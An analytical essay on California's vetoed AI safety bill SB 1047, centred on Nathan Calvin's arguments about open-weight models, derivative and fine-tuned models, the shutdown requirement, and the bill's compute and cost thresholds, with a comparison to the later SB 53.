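# Nathan Calvin on Open-Weight Models and Derivative Models in California's SB 1047

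## Nathan Calvin's role in SB 1047 and the bill's basic terms

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required the companies that train them to test for catastrophic risks, and it would have let the state's Attorney General sue those that broke its rules. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who helped draft the bill, was one of its main public defenders. Much of his defense concerned its effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

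Calvin illustrated the dispute with a hypothetical case in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, recorded on 19 August 2024. In his example, Meta, which publishes its Llama models for download, trains a "Llama 7" and learns from its own tests that the model can very easily exploit unknown software flaws in critical infrastructure. Meta adds a guardrail so that the model refuses such requests, then publishes it. A stranger removes the guardrail very cheaply and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought Meta could not disclaim all responsibility, because anyone could have foreseen the modification. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised the opposing worry that a company is less likely to publish a model if it has to answer for what strangers do with it.

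### Calvin and the bill's sponsors

In 2024 Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit known for a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. In *Emergency Pod*, a May 2024 debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Calvin said the Center created the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including state senator Scott Wiener, kept approaching it, and a charity's tax status restricts direct policy work.

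The Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group, and Economic Security California Action, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that backs a bill and helps write it. The legislator who introduces the bill, in this case Wiener, is called the author, though in Congress that person would be called the sponsor. Wiener had put out an "intent bill" in 2023, a statement of aims with little detail, and then looked for organisations to turn it into full legislation. According to Calvin, the sponsors gave technical advice and proposed language, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions.

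So Calvin is well placed to know what a clause was for. But he was also campaigning for the bill, and a court would have had to apply its text, whatever the drafters had intended. The text and the drafters' intent differ in at least one place, the definition of a modified model.

Calvin later moved to Encode, formerly Encode Justice. His staff profile there, *Nathan Calvin*, gives his title as General Counsel and lists Stanford degrees in law and public policy and earlier work for the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The Berkman Klein Center's speaker page for an April 2026 event, also titled *Nathan Calvin*, adds a second title, VP of State Affairs, and describes him as a central figure behind SB 53, the narrower California AI transparency law that followed the veto.

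### Why nobody can recall a published model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Producing them takes an enormous amount of computing, but anyone who has the resulting file and suitable hardware can run the model.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data, which changes its weights. Companies use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else can use it to teach the model to stop refusing. It usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. This makes the guardrail in the Llama 7 case very fragile, because the guardrail is stored in the weights and the stranger has a copy of them.

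With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests to it. If the company discovers a problem, it can change the model, block an account or withdraw the service. If Meta deleted an open-weight model from its site, every downloaded copy would keep working, and Meta could not reach those copies or count them. Calvin pointed out that closed models have unreliable guardrails too, since users find ways to get around their refusals. That's true, but a closed developer can respond after the first misuse and an open-weight developer mostly can't. The drafters accepted this point and limited the bill's shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controls.

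### Who and what the bill covered

Four definitions in the bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have determined how it applied to a case like Llama 7.

SB 1047 defined a **covered model** as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model could also create a new one if it used at least 3×10^25 FLOP costing more than $10 million. A state agency could have changed the FLOP thresholds from 2027. According to 80,000 Hours, no model that existed in August 2024 was large enough to qualify.

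A **developer** was whoever did that initial training or that heavy fine-tuning, and nearly all of the bill's duties fell on developers. The stranger in Calvin's case would not have been a developer, because they had spent very little. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned plain-language guide to the August text, states that a person who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of compute has no obligations under the bill.

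A **covered model derivative** was, roughly, a copy or modified version of a covered model. The text lists unmodified copies, copies altered after training by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and fine-tuned copies that fall short of being new covered models. The last item is oddly worded, because it describes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, this means a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is neither a new covered model nor a derivative, even though cheap fine-tuning is the most obvious way to remove a guardrail.

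The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this. The *Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version, and Rodriguez said that below $10 million the original developer holds responsibility. A defendant's lawyers would surely have raised the error, but it might not have mattered much in practice. The required tests had to address post-training modifications, expressly including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and a harm could count if the original covered model had materially enabled it, whatever the status of the altered copy.

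**Critical harm** was the kind of disaster that the bill was meant to prevent:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
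- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's work had not caused or materially enabled. It also did not cover deepfakes, job losses or racial bias in government systems. Calvin said in the May debate that he cared about those problems too, but that this bill was about catastrophes.

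### What a developer had to do

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers
- have the means to carry out a full shutdown promptly
- write a safety and security protocol that described its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, publish a redacted copy, and put senior staff in charge of following it

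Before releasing the model, or using it for anything much beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to:

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm
- keep records of the tests, detailed enough for an outsider to repeat them
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, for derivatives as well as for the original
- take reasonable care that people could trace the actions of the model and its derivatives back to them

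The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This was the strongest provision for open weights because it could have stopped a publication outright. The remaining duties were ongoing: a yearly audit by an outside firm starting in 2026, a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident.

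Calvin described all this as writing into law what the large AI companies had already promised to do voluntarily. He called the bill modest, with no licensing, no government testing of models and no strict liability (liability regardless of how careful the company had been). He thought compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training. This was a rough guess based on conversations with people familiar with the work, and Calvin wanted the bill to pass. The estimate also leaves out open-weight developers' main worry, which was having to withhold a model.

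Calvin also told 80,000 Hours that the latest draft did not use the words "open source" and treated large developers alike. He was slightly off about the wording, because the final text reserves a seat on a nine-member oversight board for someone from the open-source community. The duties above do treat large developers alike, whether or not they publish their weights.

### From introduction to veto

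Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill went through ten amended versions, eight of them before August, so critics may have read different versions. The March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model that could be expected to perform about as well, regardless of training cost. Developers would have had to certify their safety findings, under penalty of perjury, to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The full Senate passed a later version on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

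The largest rewrite before final passage came on 15 August, when the Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill with amendments, 11 to 3. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" with the more familiar duty to take reasonable care. The same amendments added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. The new text appeared on 19 August, the day of Calvin's 80,000 Hours interview, so his remarks there, unlike those in the May debate, are about a version very close to the final bill.

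After a final round of amendments on 22 August, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 on 29 August. The enrolled bill lists the same passage dates. The bill reached Governor Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

Some of the bill's ideas have come back since. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on kill switches, mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). He released policy recommendations in November (LAist, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

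### Calvin's view of open release, and of his critics

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that he thought open source was "really good" and that he was excited about it. He expected the best open model below the $100 million threshold to improve a lot every year without ever being covered by SB 1047. He was prepared to see a release blocked if the model cost more than $100 million, testing showed that it could be used to cause a catastrophe, and the developer could not publish it in a way that prevented such use. He called this a "pretty narrow circumstance". He didn't say how much danger was too much, and the bill didn't set a number either, using the phrase "unreasonable risk" instead.

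Of his opponents, Calvin spoke most respectfully of Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and open-source advocate. By Calvin's account, Howard accepts that the risks may be real but thinks no government should be able to forbid publishing model weights, because they are a long list of numbers. Calvin, who once spent a summer working at the American Civil Liberties Union, said he understood the appeal of hard lines like this. But he didn't think the line could hold for a list of numbers that could shut down the electric grid, and he compared describing weights this way to calling plutonium a mere combination of molecules.

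I think the comparison is fair as far as it goes, but it would not move someone who holds Howard's view on principle.

On that view, no test result could justify a ban, whereas Calvin's position depends entirely on test results, and therefore on how well anyone can measure what a model might do after strangers have modified it. Calvin also cited Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as a strong supporter of open weights who still considered the bill reasonable.

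Calvin sorted the criticism of SB 1047 into false claims and good-faith objections. His main example of a false claim was that the bill would send startup founders to prison. He said that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million, that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and that the perjury clause had been removed anyway. He also said that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was wrong to claim in an open letter that the shutdown requirement applied to open models.

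He was right about the prison claim as it applied to the August text. The March text supports the critics slightly more, because it could have covered a small company that cheaply matched the performance of a much larger model, and that company would have had to certify its findings under penalty of perjury. Even then, only a founder who lied on purpose would have risked prosecution under that clause.

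Calvin considered some objections fairer than others, including doubts about whether California could find the money and technical staff for a new regulator, and the point that some dangerous models would fall below the bill's thresholds. He put the open-weight objection in this group too. The bill would not cover startups themselves, but many of them build on models that larger companies publish, and those companies might publish less if they had to take reasonable care over what third parties did with them. Calvin granted that open-weight developers might find this duty harder to meet than closed developers would, but he thought it should apply to both.

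## The shutdown requirement and copies outside the developer's control

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have an off switch ready before it began training a covered model. Open-source advocates attacked this requirement early on because nobody can switch off copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. The bill's wording on this point was much less clear in its first four months, but by August 2024 it did not require anyone to shut down such copies.

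### What the off switch had to do

The final text of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative that a developer controlled. The developer also had to consider the risk that a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance if a power company relied on the model.

The bill let each developer decide how to shut a model down and, mostly, when. It listed no emergencies that required a shutdown, so each developer set its own conditions in its safety and security protocol.

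The shutdown switch could be outside the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of amendments the committee proposed that June, explains that a developer could build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model. In practice, this means being able to stop the machines. A switch stored in the weights would have been as fragile as the guardrail in Calvin's Llama 7 example.

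So a developer's duty depended on which copies it controlled, and the bill did not define control.

### Three copies of the same model

Suppose that Meta trains Llama 7 and that it is large enough to be a covered model.

Meta can stop a copy on its own servers, so the shutdown requirement applies to that copy in full. This is true even if Meta plans to publish the weights later, because until then it holds every copy. A company that serves a model to the public runs many copies at once, and the bill counted each unmodified copy as a derivative, so the shutdown definition had to mention derivatives. Read literally, the drafting slip about cheap fine-tuning might have let Meta leave a copy that it had fine-tuned for $50,000 out of its shutdown plans, even if the copy ran on Meta's own servers. It's hard to imagine a court accepting this reading.

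Early drafts expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement", but the final text dropped those words. The requirement probably still covered a copy Meta ran on rented machines, because Meta would decide when it ran and when it stopped. A separate clause on large cloud operators supports this reading, since it refers to models running on an operator's machines as being under the customer's control. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, that clause also required the operator to be able to shut down whatever resources the customer was using to train or run models. The penalty for a first violation was up to $50,000.

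Meta can't shut down a copy of its model that a stranger has downloaded, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the shutdown requirement did not extend to such copies. If the stranger ran the copy on their own hardware, nobody had a duty to be able to switch it off. Renting computing power from a large cloud company would usually have made no difference, because the company's duty began at the amount of computing needed to train a covered model, and stripping out a guardrail takes a tiny fraction of that.

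Some cases in between are harder. Meta might license the model to one company under a negotiated contract that lets Meta order it switched off. Meta would then have a legal right to stop the copy but no physical means of doing so, and a court would have had to decide whether that right amounted to control. The bill's instruction that courts construe it liberally to carry out its purposes might have helped the Attorney General here, but even a liberal reading of "controlled" could hardly have covered an anonymous download.

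### How the wording changed

The definition went through at least four forms in 2024:

| Date | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 7 February | All copies and derivatives on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
| 5 June | Copies and derivatives on computers held by the original developer or a large cloud operator, except models obtained under a standard public licence |
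| 18 June (committee proposal) | Training, the covered model, and derivatives controlled by a developer |
| 22 August and final text | Training, plus the covered model and derivatives where a developer controls them |

The phrase "a person" was in Wiener's original text and in the California Legislature's version of 16 April, and it remained until the amendments of 5 June. It was therefore still there when Calvin debated the bill in May and when the full Senate passed it on 21 May.

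Did it leave room for the critics' reading? I would be odd to deny it.

 

The bill defined "person" to include any individual or company. It also defined "developer", and used that word in the neighbouring clause on keeping weights from escaping "the developer's custody". A careful reader could fairly conclude that "a person" in the shutdown requirement meant anyone, and that a developer therefore had to be able to shut down every downloaded copy.

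There is a decent case against the critics' reading. Every computer is in somebody's possession, so on that reading the phrase limits nothing, and courts try not to read words in a way that leaves them with no effect. The duty also fell on the developer, and a court would hesitate to conclude that the legislature had demanded the impossible. The wording was probably broad because the bill also gave cloud operators a shutdown duty, and one definition had to cover both groups. The California Legislature's June text replaced "a person" with those two groups. The drafters probably meant the narrower reading from the start, but a company deciding whether to publish a model that had been very expensive to develop would have been unwise to rely on that.

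The early text did, however, exempt a developer from the shutdown requirement if it could rule out dangerous capabilities in its model, with a margin for safety. The Assembly committee removed this exemption in June. The amended requirement applied to every covered model, but to fewer copies of each.

The licence exception of 5 June was the first direct attempt to address open weights. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains it as a response to open-source supporters, who worried that only closed models could comply. The exception applied where the licensor had not granted the licence at its own discretion and the parties had not negotiated it separately. These conditions describe an ordinary open licence, which anyone can accept. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and didn't go far enough.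 The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this complaint when it proposed the simpler test of control.

The committee's version also had two flaws. It applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. This omission had limited effect, because an unmodified download counted as a derivative and so had to meet the control test anyway. The version also defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the listed activities, which, read literally, would have let a developer comply with the ability to stop only training. The California Legislature's text of 22 August fixed both problems.

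### Fei-Fei Li's article and Calvin's reply

In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li published an article in Fortune, which Calvin called a letter, arguing that the shutdown requirement would damage open-source AI. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited it when she came out against the bill. Calvin, who described himself as a fan of Pelosi, told 80,000 Hours that he found her opposition "a little bit painful". He said that one part of Li's article "just is false", because the bill specifically exempted open models from the shutdown requirement.

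Calvin was right that the shutdown requirement in the August text did not cover downloaded copies. The Assembly committee had said the same two months earlier, assuring the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The committee's view deserves some weight because it was explaining its own amendment. "Specifically exempted" is a little strong, though. The final definition didn't mention open models, which were exempt because of the word "controlled". The licence clause of 5 June came closer to a specific exemption, but within two weeks the committee proposed replacing it.

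The older reading was still circulating on 19 August, when THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted a statement by the AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI. The Alliance said that developers would need a control able to halt a model "and all derivative models", and that the bill did not explain how an open-source developer could do this. The same statement objected to the bill's coverage of models with "similar performance" to the largest ones, a test that Wiener had removed on 5 June. So the Alliance was almost certainly describing an earlier version of the bill, an understandable mistake given how many versions there had been in a few months.

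Calvin's reply still leaves some concerns about shutdown and open source unresolved. The Chamber of Commerce had objected both to the shutdown requirement and to liability for uses that a developer could not control. The June amendment addressed the shutdown requirement but not the liability.

### What a court could still order

Besides requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, earlier versions of the bill let a court order a shutdown. The committee's June version let the Attorney General seek a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights, among other remedies, if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The law firm Foley (2024) found both remedies in the 3 July text, along with orders to modify a model.

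The August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion. Calvin presented this as bringing the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called that bar "high but reachable when truly necessary".

The change had a limited effect because the final text still allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could still have ordered a developer to shut down or even delete its own copies if the facts justified it. The developer benefited in that the bill no longer listed these remedies for the judge to consider.

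A court order against Meta would have achieved little once a model was in circulation. Deleting Meta's own weights might have made things worse, since Meta could no longer have studied a model that others still had. An injunction would have been far more useful before publication, if the Attorney General learned of the danger in time.

### Whether the exemption was a good idea

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI policy, objected to the exemption from the opposite side to Li, arguing that a shutdown limited to the developer's own copies fails when it is most needed. The Llama 7 case supports his argument, since Meta could shut down everything it controls without slowing the stranger's attack.

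The shutdown requirement also doesn't cover stolen copies of a closed model's weights, because those copies are outside the developer's control. The bill had to rely on its security rules to prevent such thefts. Publication, unlike theft, is the developer's deliberate choice. A developer that published its weights and stopped hosting the model would have had almost nothing left to shut down.

Mowshowitz is right about what the requirement could do, but the obvious fix would amount to a ban. If developers had to be able to stop every copy, they could never publish a covered model, however harmless it looked in testing. Calvin wanted to block a release only if testing showed a serious danger, and he could not have kept that position without something like this exemption. A shutdown switch hidden in the weights would not have helped much, because the people it was meant to stop would be the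 most likely to remove it.

The exemption gave open-weight developers only limited relief. The drafters put "controlled by the developer" into the rules on securing derivatives and reporting incidents involving them, but left it out of the duty to put safeguards in place before release and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Those last two provisions covered derivatives no matter who held them.

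The developer's inability to shut down copies of a published model would also have counted against publication. A company that hosts a closed model can cite its ability to withdraw the model when arguing that the remaining risk is reasonable, but a company that publishes weights can't. The same test results might therefore have justified offering Llama 7 as a hosted service but not publishing its weights. Meta could sensibly have hosted the model for some months first, while it could still shut it down, and published the weights only if it found nothing alarming. The bill allowed this but did not require it.

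## Compute and cost thresholds for original and fine-tuned models

Calvin's assurances to the open-source community depended heavily on SB 1047's size limits, which critics attacked as both too broad and too narrow.

The final text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, set these figures for compute and cost, and a model had to meet both:

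| Model | Compute | Cost of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| New model | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $100 million |
| Fine-tuned version of a covered model that becomes a new covered model | At least 3×10^25 FLOP | More than $10 million |

The bill based cost on the average market price of cloud computing when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed it. Salaries and data didn't count, and a company couldn't get under the limit by negotiating a discount. The dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation from 2026.

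Starting in 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the two compute thresholds but not the two dollar thresholds. Calvin could therefore fairly call the $10 million floor permanent, in the sense that only the legislature could change it.

### How the fine-tuning line changed

The version of the bill that Calvin debated in May 2024 set no limit on how much fine-tuning a model could undergo and still count as a derivative. A company could take someone else's open model and do half as much training again, and the result would still be a derivative of the original. During that debate, Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested a cut-off, drawing partly on a proposal by Zvi Mowshowitz. Labenz argued that at some point the second company is building something new and should be responsible for it. Calvin thought it fair to distinguish the trivial removal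 of a guardrail from retraining that took 10 or 50 percent of the original training cost, and he said an amendment to clarify the difference seemed reasonable.

Wiener's amendments of 5 June set the fine-tuning threshold at 25 percent of the compute used for the original model and introduced the $100 million condition, ten weeks before the August rewrite. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), welcomed the 25 percent rule as more or less what he had proposed. Under it, whoever did most of the work would bear the consequences. Fine-tuners had to know how much compute the original model had taken, so the June amendments also required developers to supply that information.

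On 18 June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a fixed figure of 3×10^25 FLOP instead, with no minimum cost. The law firm Orrick (2024) described the same rule on 19 July. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum.

The fixed fine-tuning threshold was close to the earlier 25 percent threshold for a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, but only 3 percent of the original training compute for a model trained with ten times as much. A fixed number is easier to apply, but it would have let developers of the largest models transfer responsibility to someone who had fine-tuned the model with a small fraction of the original compute.

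### Llama 3.1 405B as a test case

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the best estimates he had seen put the training cost of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, "well under $100 million". Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 (2024) lists 30.84 million Nvidia H100 GPU hours for training it, which comes to about $62 million at $2 an hour and $123 million at $4. Labenz used the $4 rate in May when he guessed that the model, which Meta was still training, would cost about $200 million.

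Calvin was right at $2 but wrong at $4. The bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B at any price, because Meta reported using 3.8×10^25 FLOP, well under half of what the bill required.

Meta's figures also allow a rough conversion between the compute and cost tests. Each chip-hour delivered about 1.2×10^18 FLOP. At that efficiency, 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $162 million at $2 per chip-hour and $325 million at $4. Mowshowitz cited a much lower estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, of $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. On Clark's lower figure, a model could pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and still fall outside the bill because it cost too little. A model could also cost $150 million and, on Meta's figures, fall outside the bill because it used too little compute. A developer near the thresholds would have had some room to choose among reasonable assumptions.

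### Who becomes a developer by fine-tuning

Suppose a company publishes a model that cost $150 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and someone then spends $5,000 fine-tuning it. The fine-tuner is far below both limits, so the original company remains responsible for guarding against such changes. Because of the drafting slip in the definition of a derivative, the $5,000 version is not literally a derivative, at least if the fine-tuner changed the original weights. But many cheap fine-tunes leave those weights unchanged and add a small file of extra ones. A lawyer could argue that the result is an unmodified copy "combined with other software", which the bill did count as a derivative.

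If the fine-tuner spends $12 million and uses at least 3×10^25 FLOP, the result is a new covered model and the fine-tuner is its developer. If the fine-tuner spends the same amount but uses less compute, the result is a derivative and the fine-tuner has no obligations under the bill, even though the cost exceeds $10 million.

In 2024, a $12 million fine-tune was far more likely to fall short of the bill's compute threshold than to meet it. At Llama's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, $12 million buys about 7×10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the required 3×10^25, which would have cost about $49 million. Supporters and critics tended to talk about a $10 million threshold, and Rodriguez, summarizing the bill for 80,000 Hours, said responsibility passed to the fine-tuner at that point. In practice, the threshold would have been several times higher until computing became much cheaper or the agency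 lowered the compute requirement.

This strengthens a complaint Labenz made in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, recorded in August 2024. He thought the $10 million threshold was too high, because ordinary fine-tuning jobs can cost $5 or $100. He also thought the rule might be unfair to Meta and too easy on companies that build products on its models, especially products that act on their own. He wanted small teams to share some responsibility without having to publish long safety policies, but the August version of the bill had no intermediate category for them.

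Calvin explained that if three groups fine-tuned a model in turn, at $4 million each, the August amendments would have counted each group separately, partly because someone who downloads an open model may not know how much work others have already done on it. The bill's definition of a developer supports him, since it refers to a person who does the required amount of training. He added that common-law rules would stop people from splitting a job to evade the limit. The bill's definition of "person" gave a firmer basis for this, because it included a group "acting in concert". Even if a court added the three budgets together, $12 million would probably have bought too little compute to meet the threshold.

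In the last case, the base model cost $80 million, so it isn't a covered model. The fine-tuning rule doesn't apply, however much a second company spends, because the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or its derivative. Work on this base would be more training. If the second company's own run passed 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, the company would be the developer of a new covered model.

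A $30 million run is harder to classify. It brings the combined cost to $110 million, and if the total compute is above 10^26 FLOP, the Attorney General could argue that the finished model meets both tests. That argument would be strong if one company did all the work, since it could otherwise avoid the cost threshold by declaring the model finished at $99 million and then continuing training, but weak against two unrelated companies, neither of which had done enough training to be a developer.

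### Calvin's reasons for the numbers

Calvin acknowledged that the thresholds were inexact. He compared them to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which could as easily be 63 or 72 and doesn't account for how many other cars are on the road. A law that covered any model found to be dangerous after weighing every factor would match the risk more closely, but startups wouldn't know whether it applied to them.

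Calvin had a more specific reason for the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The largest models whose compute was publicly known or estimated in 2024, such as GPT-4, had used on the order of 10^25 FLOP, and there was fairly good evidence that they were not extremely dangerous. Nobody had that evidence for the next generation, so he thought scrutiny should start there. He said that a model above the threshold might turn out to be harmless.

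Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, found this unconvincing in the May debate. He said people had issued the same warning about GPT-4 when GPT-3 was the best model available, and he called the case for the threshold "vibes based". Calvin agreed that they had, but he thought it had been right to test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did before releasing it.

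Calvin is more convincing about testing, since a test that finds nothing wrong is still worthwhile if there was real doubt beforehand. But his argument only roughly shows where the threshold should be. He says each generation of GPT models used about a hundred times more compute than the last, so setting the threshold about ten times above the existing models was a judgment about how early to start.

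Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a broader objection. By Calvin's account, he called many of the risks behind the bill science fiction. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that anyone extremely confident about whether and when such risks would appear wasn't taking the question seriously, though he didn't aim the remark at LeCun. People insure their houses without being certain of a fire, and he thought a few percent chance of a disaster justified some spending on precautions. If the risks never appeared, developers would have no harm to answer for.

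Rodriguez pointed out that the bill would cost something even then, and Calvin replied that testing was cheap compared with training. That is enough to defend the tests, since only someone almost certain that the danger was imaginary would refuse a cheap check on a $100 million project. It is a weaker defense of withholding a model after an ambiguous result, because doing so could end the developer's whole open-weight strategy. LeCun's skepticism carries more weight in that case.

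Calvin gave a different reason for the $100 million condition. If anyone could make a very dangerous model for $10,000, he said, it would get out regardless of California's liability law. He preferred to aim the bill at projects large enough for a state law to influence. He conceded that some dangerous models would escape, calling this objection "quite fair", and that the bill wouldn't do much if training suddenly became 10,000 times more efficient. He was betting that efficiency would instead improve by a single-digit multiple each year.

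### Ball's "gradual death" of open models

In May, Ball accepted that the bill would not make existing open models illegal, and he thought perhaps one more generation would be safe. After that, he said, the bill amounted to "a legislated gradual death of open source AI". A fixed amount of compute gets cheaper every year, so a rule that applied only to giant companies in 2024 would eventually apply to many others.

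He was right about the May text, which still had no minimum cost and covered smaller models of similar performance. Cheaper chips would have let more developers exceed the compute threshold, and better algorithms would have brought more under the performance rule.

The June amendments dealt with most of this problem by removing the performance rule and adding the $100 million condition. As compute prices fell, developers could train larger models without the bill applying to them. Mowshowitz disliked the change because the bill would now loosen over time instead of tightening. Calvin later credited critics on social media with showing that a flat compute threshold would reach too many people. Ball called the August bill "very much improved" but still opposed it.

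The cost condition did not help open models at the frontier. If a competitive model cost more than $100 million, its developer still had to consider what others might do with the weights. Ball expected Meta to be legally responsible for the vast majority of fine-tuned versions of the then-unreleased Llama 4. Calvin had told Ball in May that he thought open release should stop at some level of capability, unless researchers found a way to make weights resist tampering. The two men therefore partly agreed about where the bill might lead. With the cost condition, open models could have kept improving, but perhaps some distance behind the best closed ones.

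### Newsom's objection and the open models of 2025

In his veto message, Newsom argued instead that a bill limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Calvin had already admitted that the bill would miss some dangerous models. He argued that state law can't contain something very cheap, which is a good defense for a $10,000 model that a hobbyist could build but a much weaker one for a model that costs $5 million or $50 million. A company with that budget usually has a name, an office and investors, and California could impose duties on it if it did business in the state. The $100 million threshold protected startups, which is a respectable reason for choosing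 it, but it also exempted far more than the models no law could control.

One example is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024. Its technical report gives 2.788 million chip-hours for training, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, which the bill's cost test probably also excluded. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, one-thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold.

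Five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed it on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, had a trillion parameters but used only 32 billion of them at a time. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens works out to about 3×10^24 FLOP. A successor trained with ten times as much compute would still have been well below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

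None of these models would have met either test. This bears out Calvin's prediction that open models below the threshold would keep getting much better, and it makes the gradual end Ball described look unlikely under the August text. It also supports Newsom, because if Llama 7 was covered for what it could do, a model with the same abilities that cost $6 million to train deserved the same tests. A comparison of two models doesn't establish a general rate of progress, but an elevenfold saving in five months is faster than the yearly improvement Calvin was counting on.

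### How SB 53 counts compute

Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold but dropped the $100 million training-cost condition. It has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. A model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes.

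Under SB 53, a company that uses 9×10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2×10^25 to refine it is over the 10^26 limit. SB 1047 left open whether such a company would be. SB 53 is more lenient toward people who build on someone else's model, because a developer must itself use, or plan to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. A startup that spent $50 million fine-tuning a covered model with 3×10^25 FLOP would have become a developer under SB 1047 but does not under SB 53.

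SB 53 places the fullest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These developers must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each released model. Developers that pass only the compute threshold have lighter disclosure duties. An earlier committee analysis had put the revenue threshold at $100 million, to spare smaller startups, and noted that the new bill would not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

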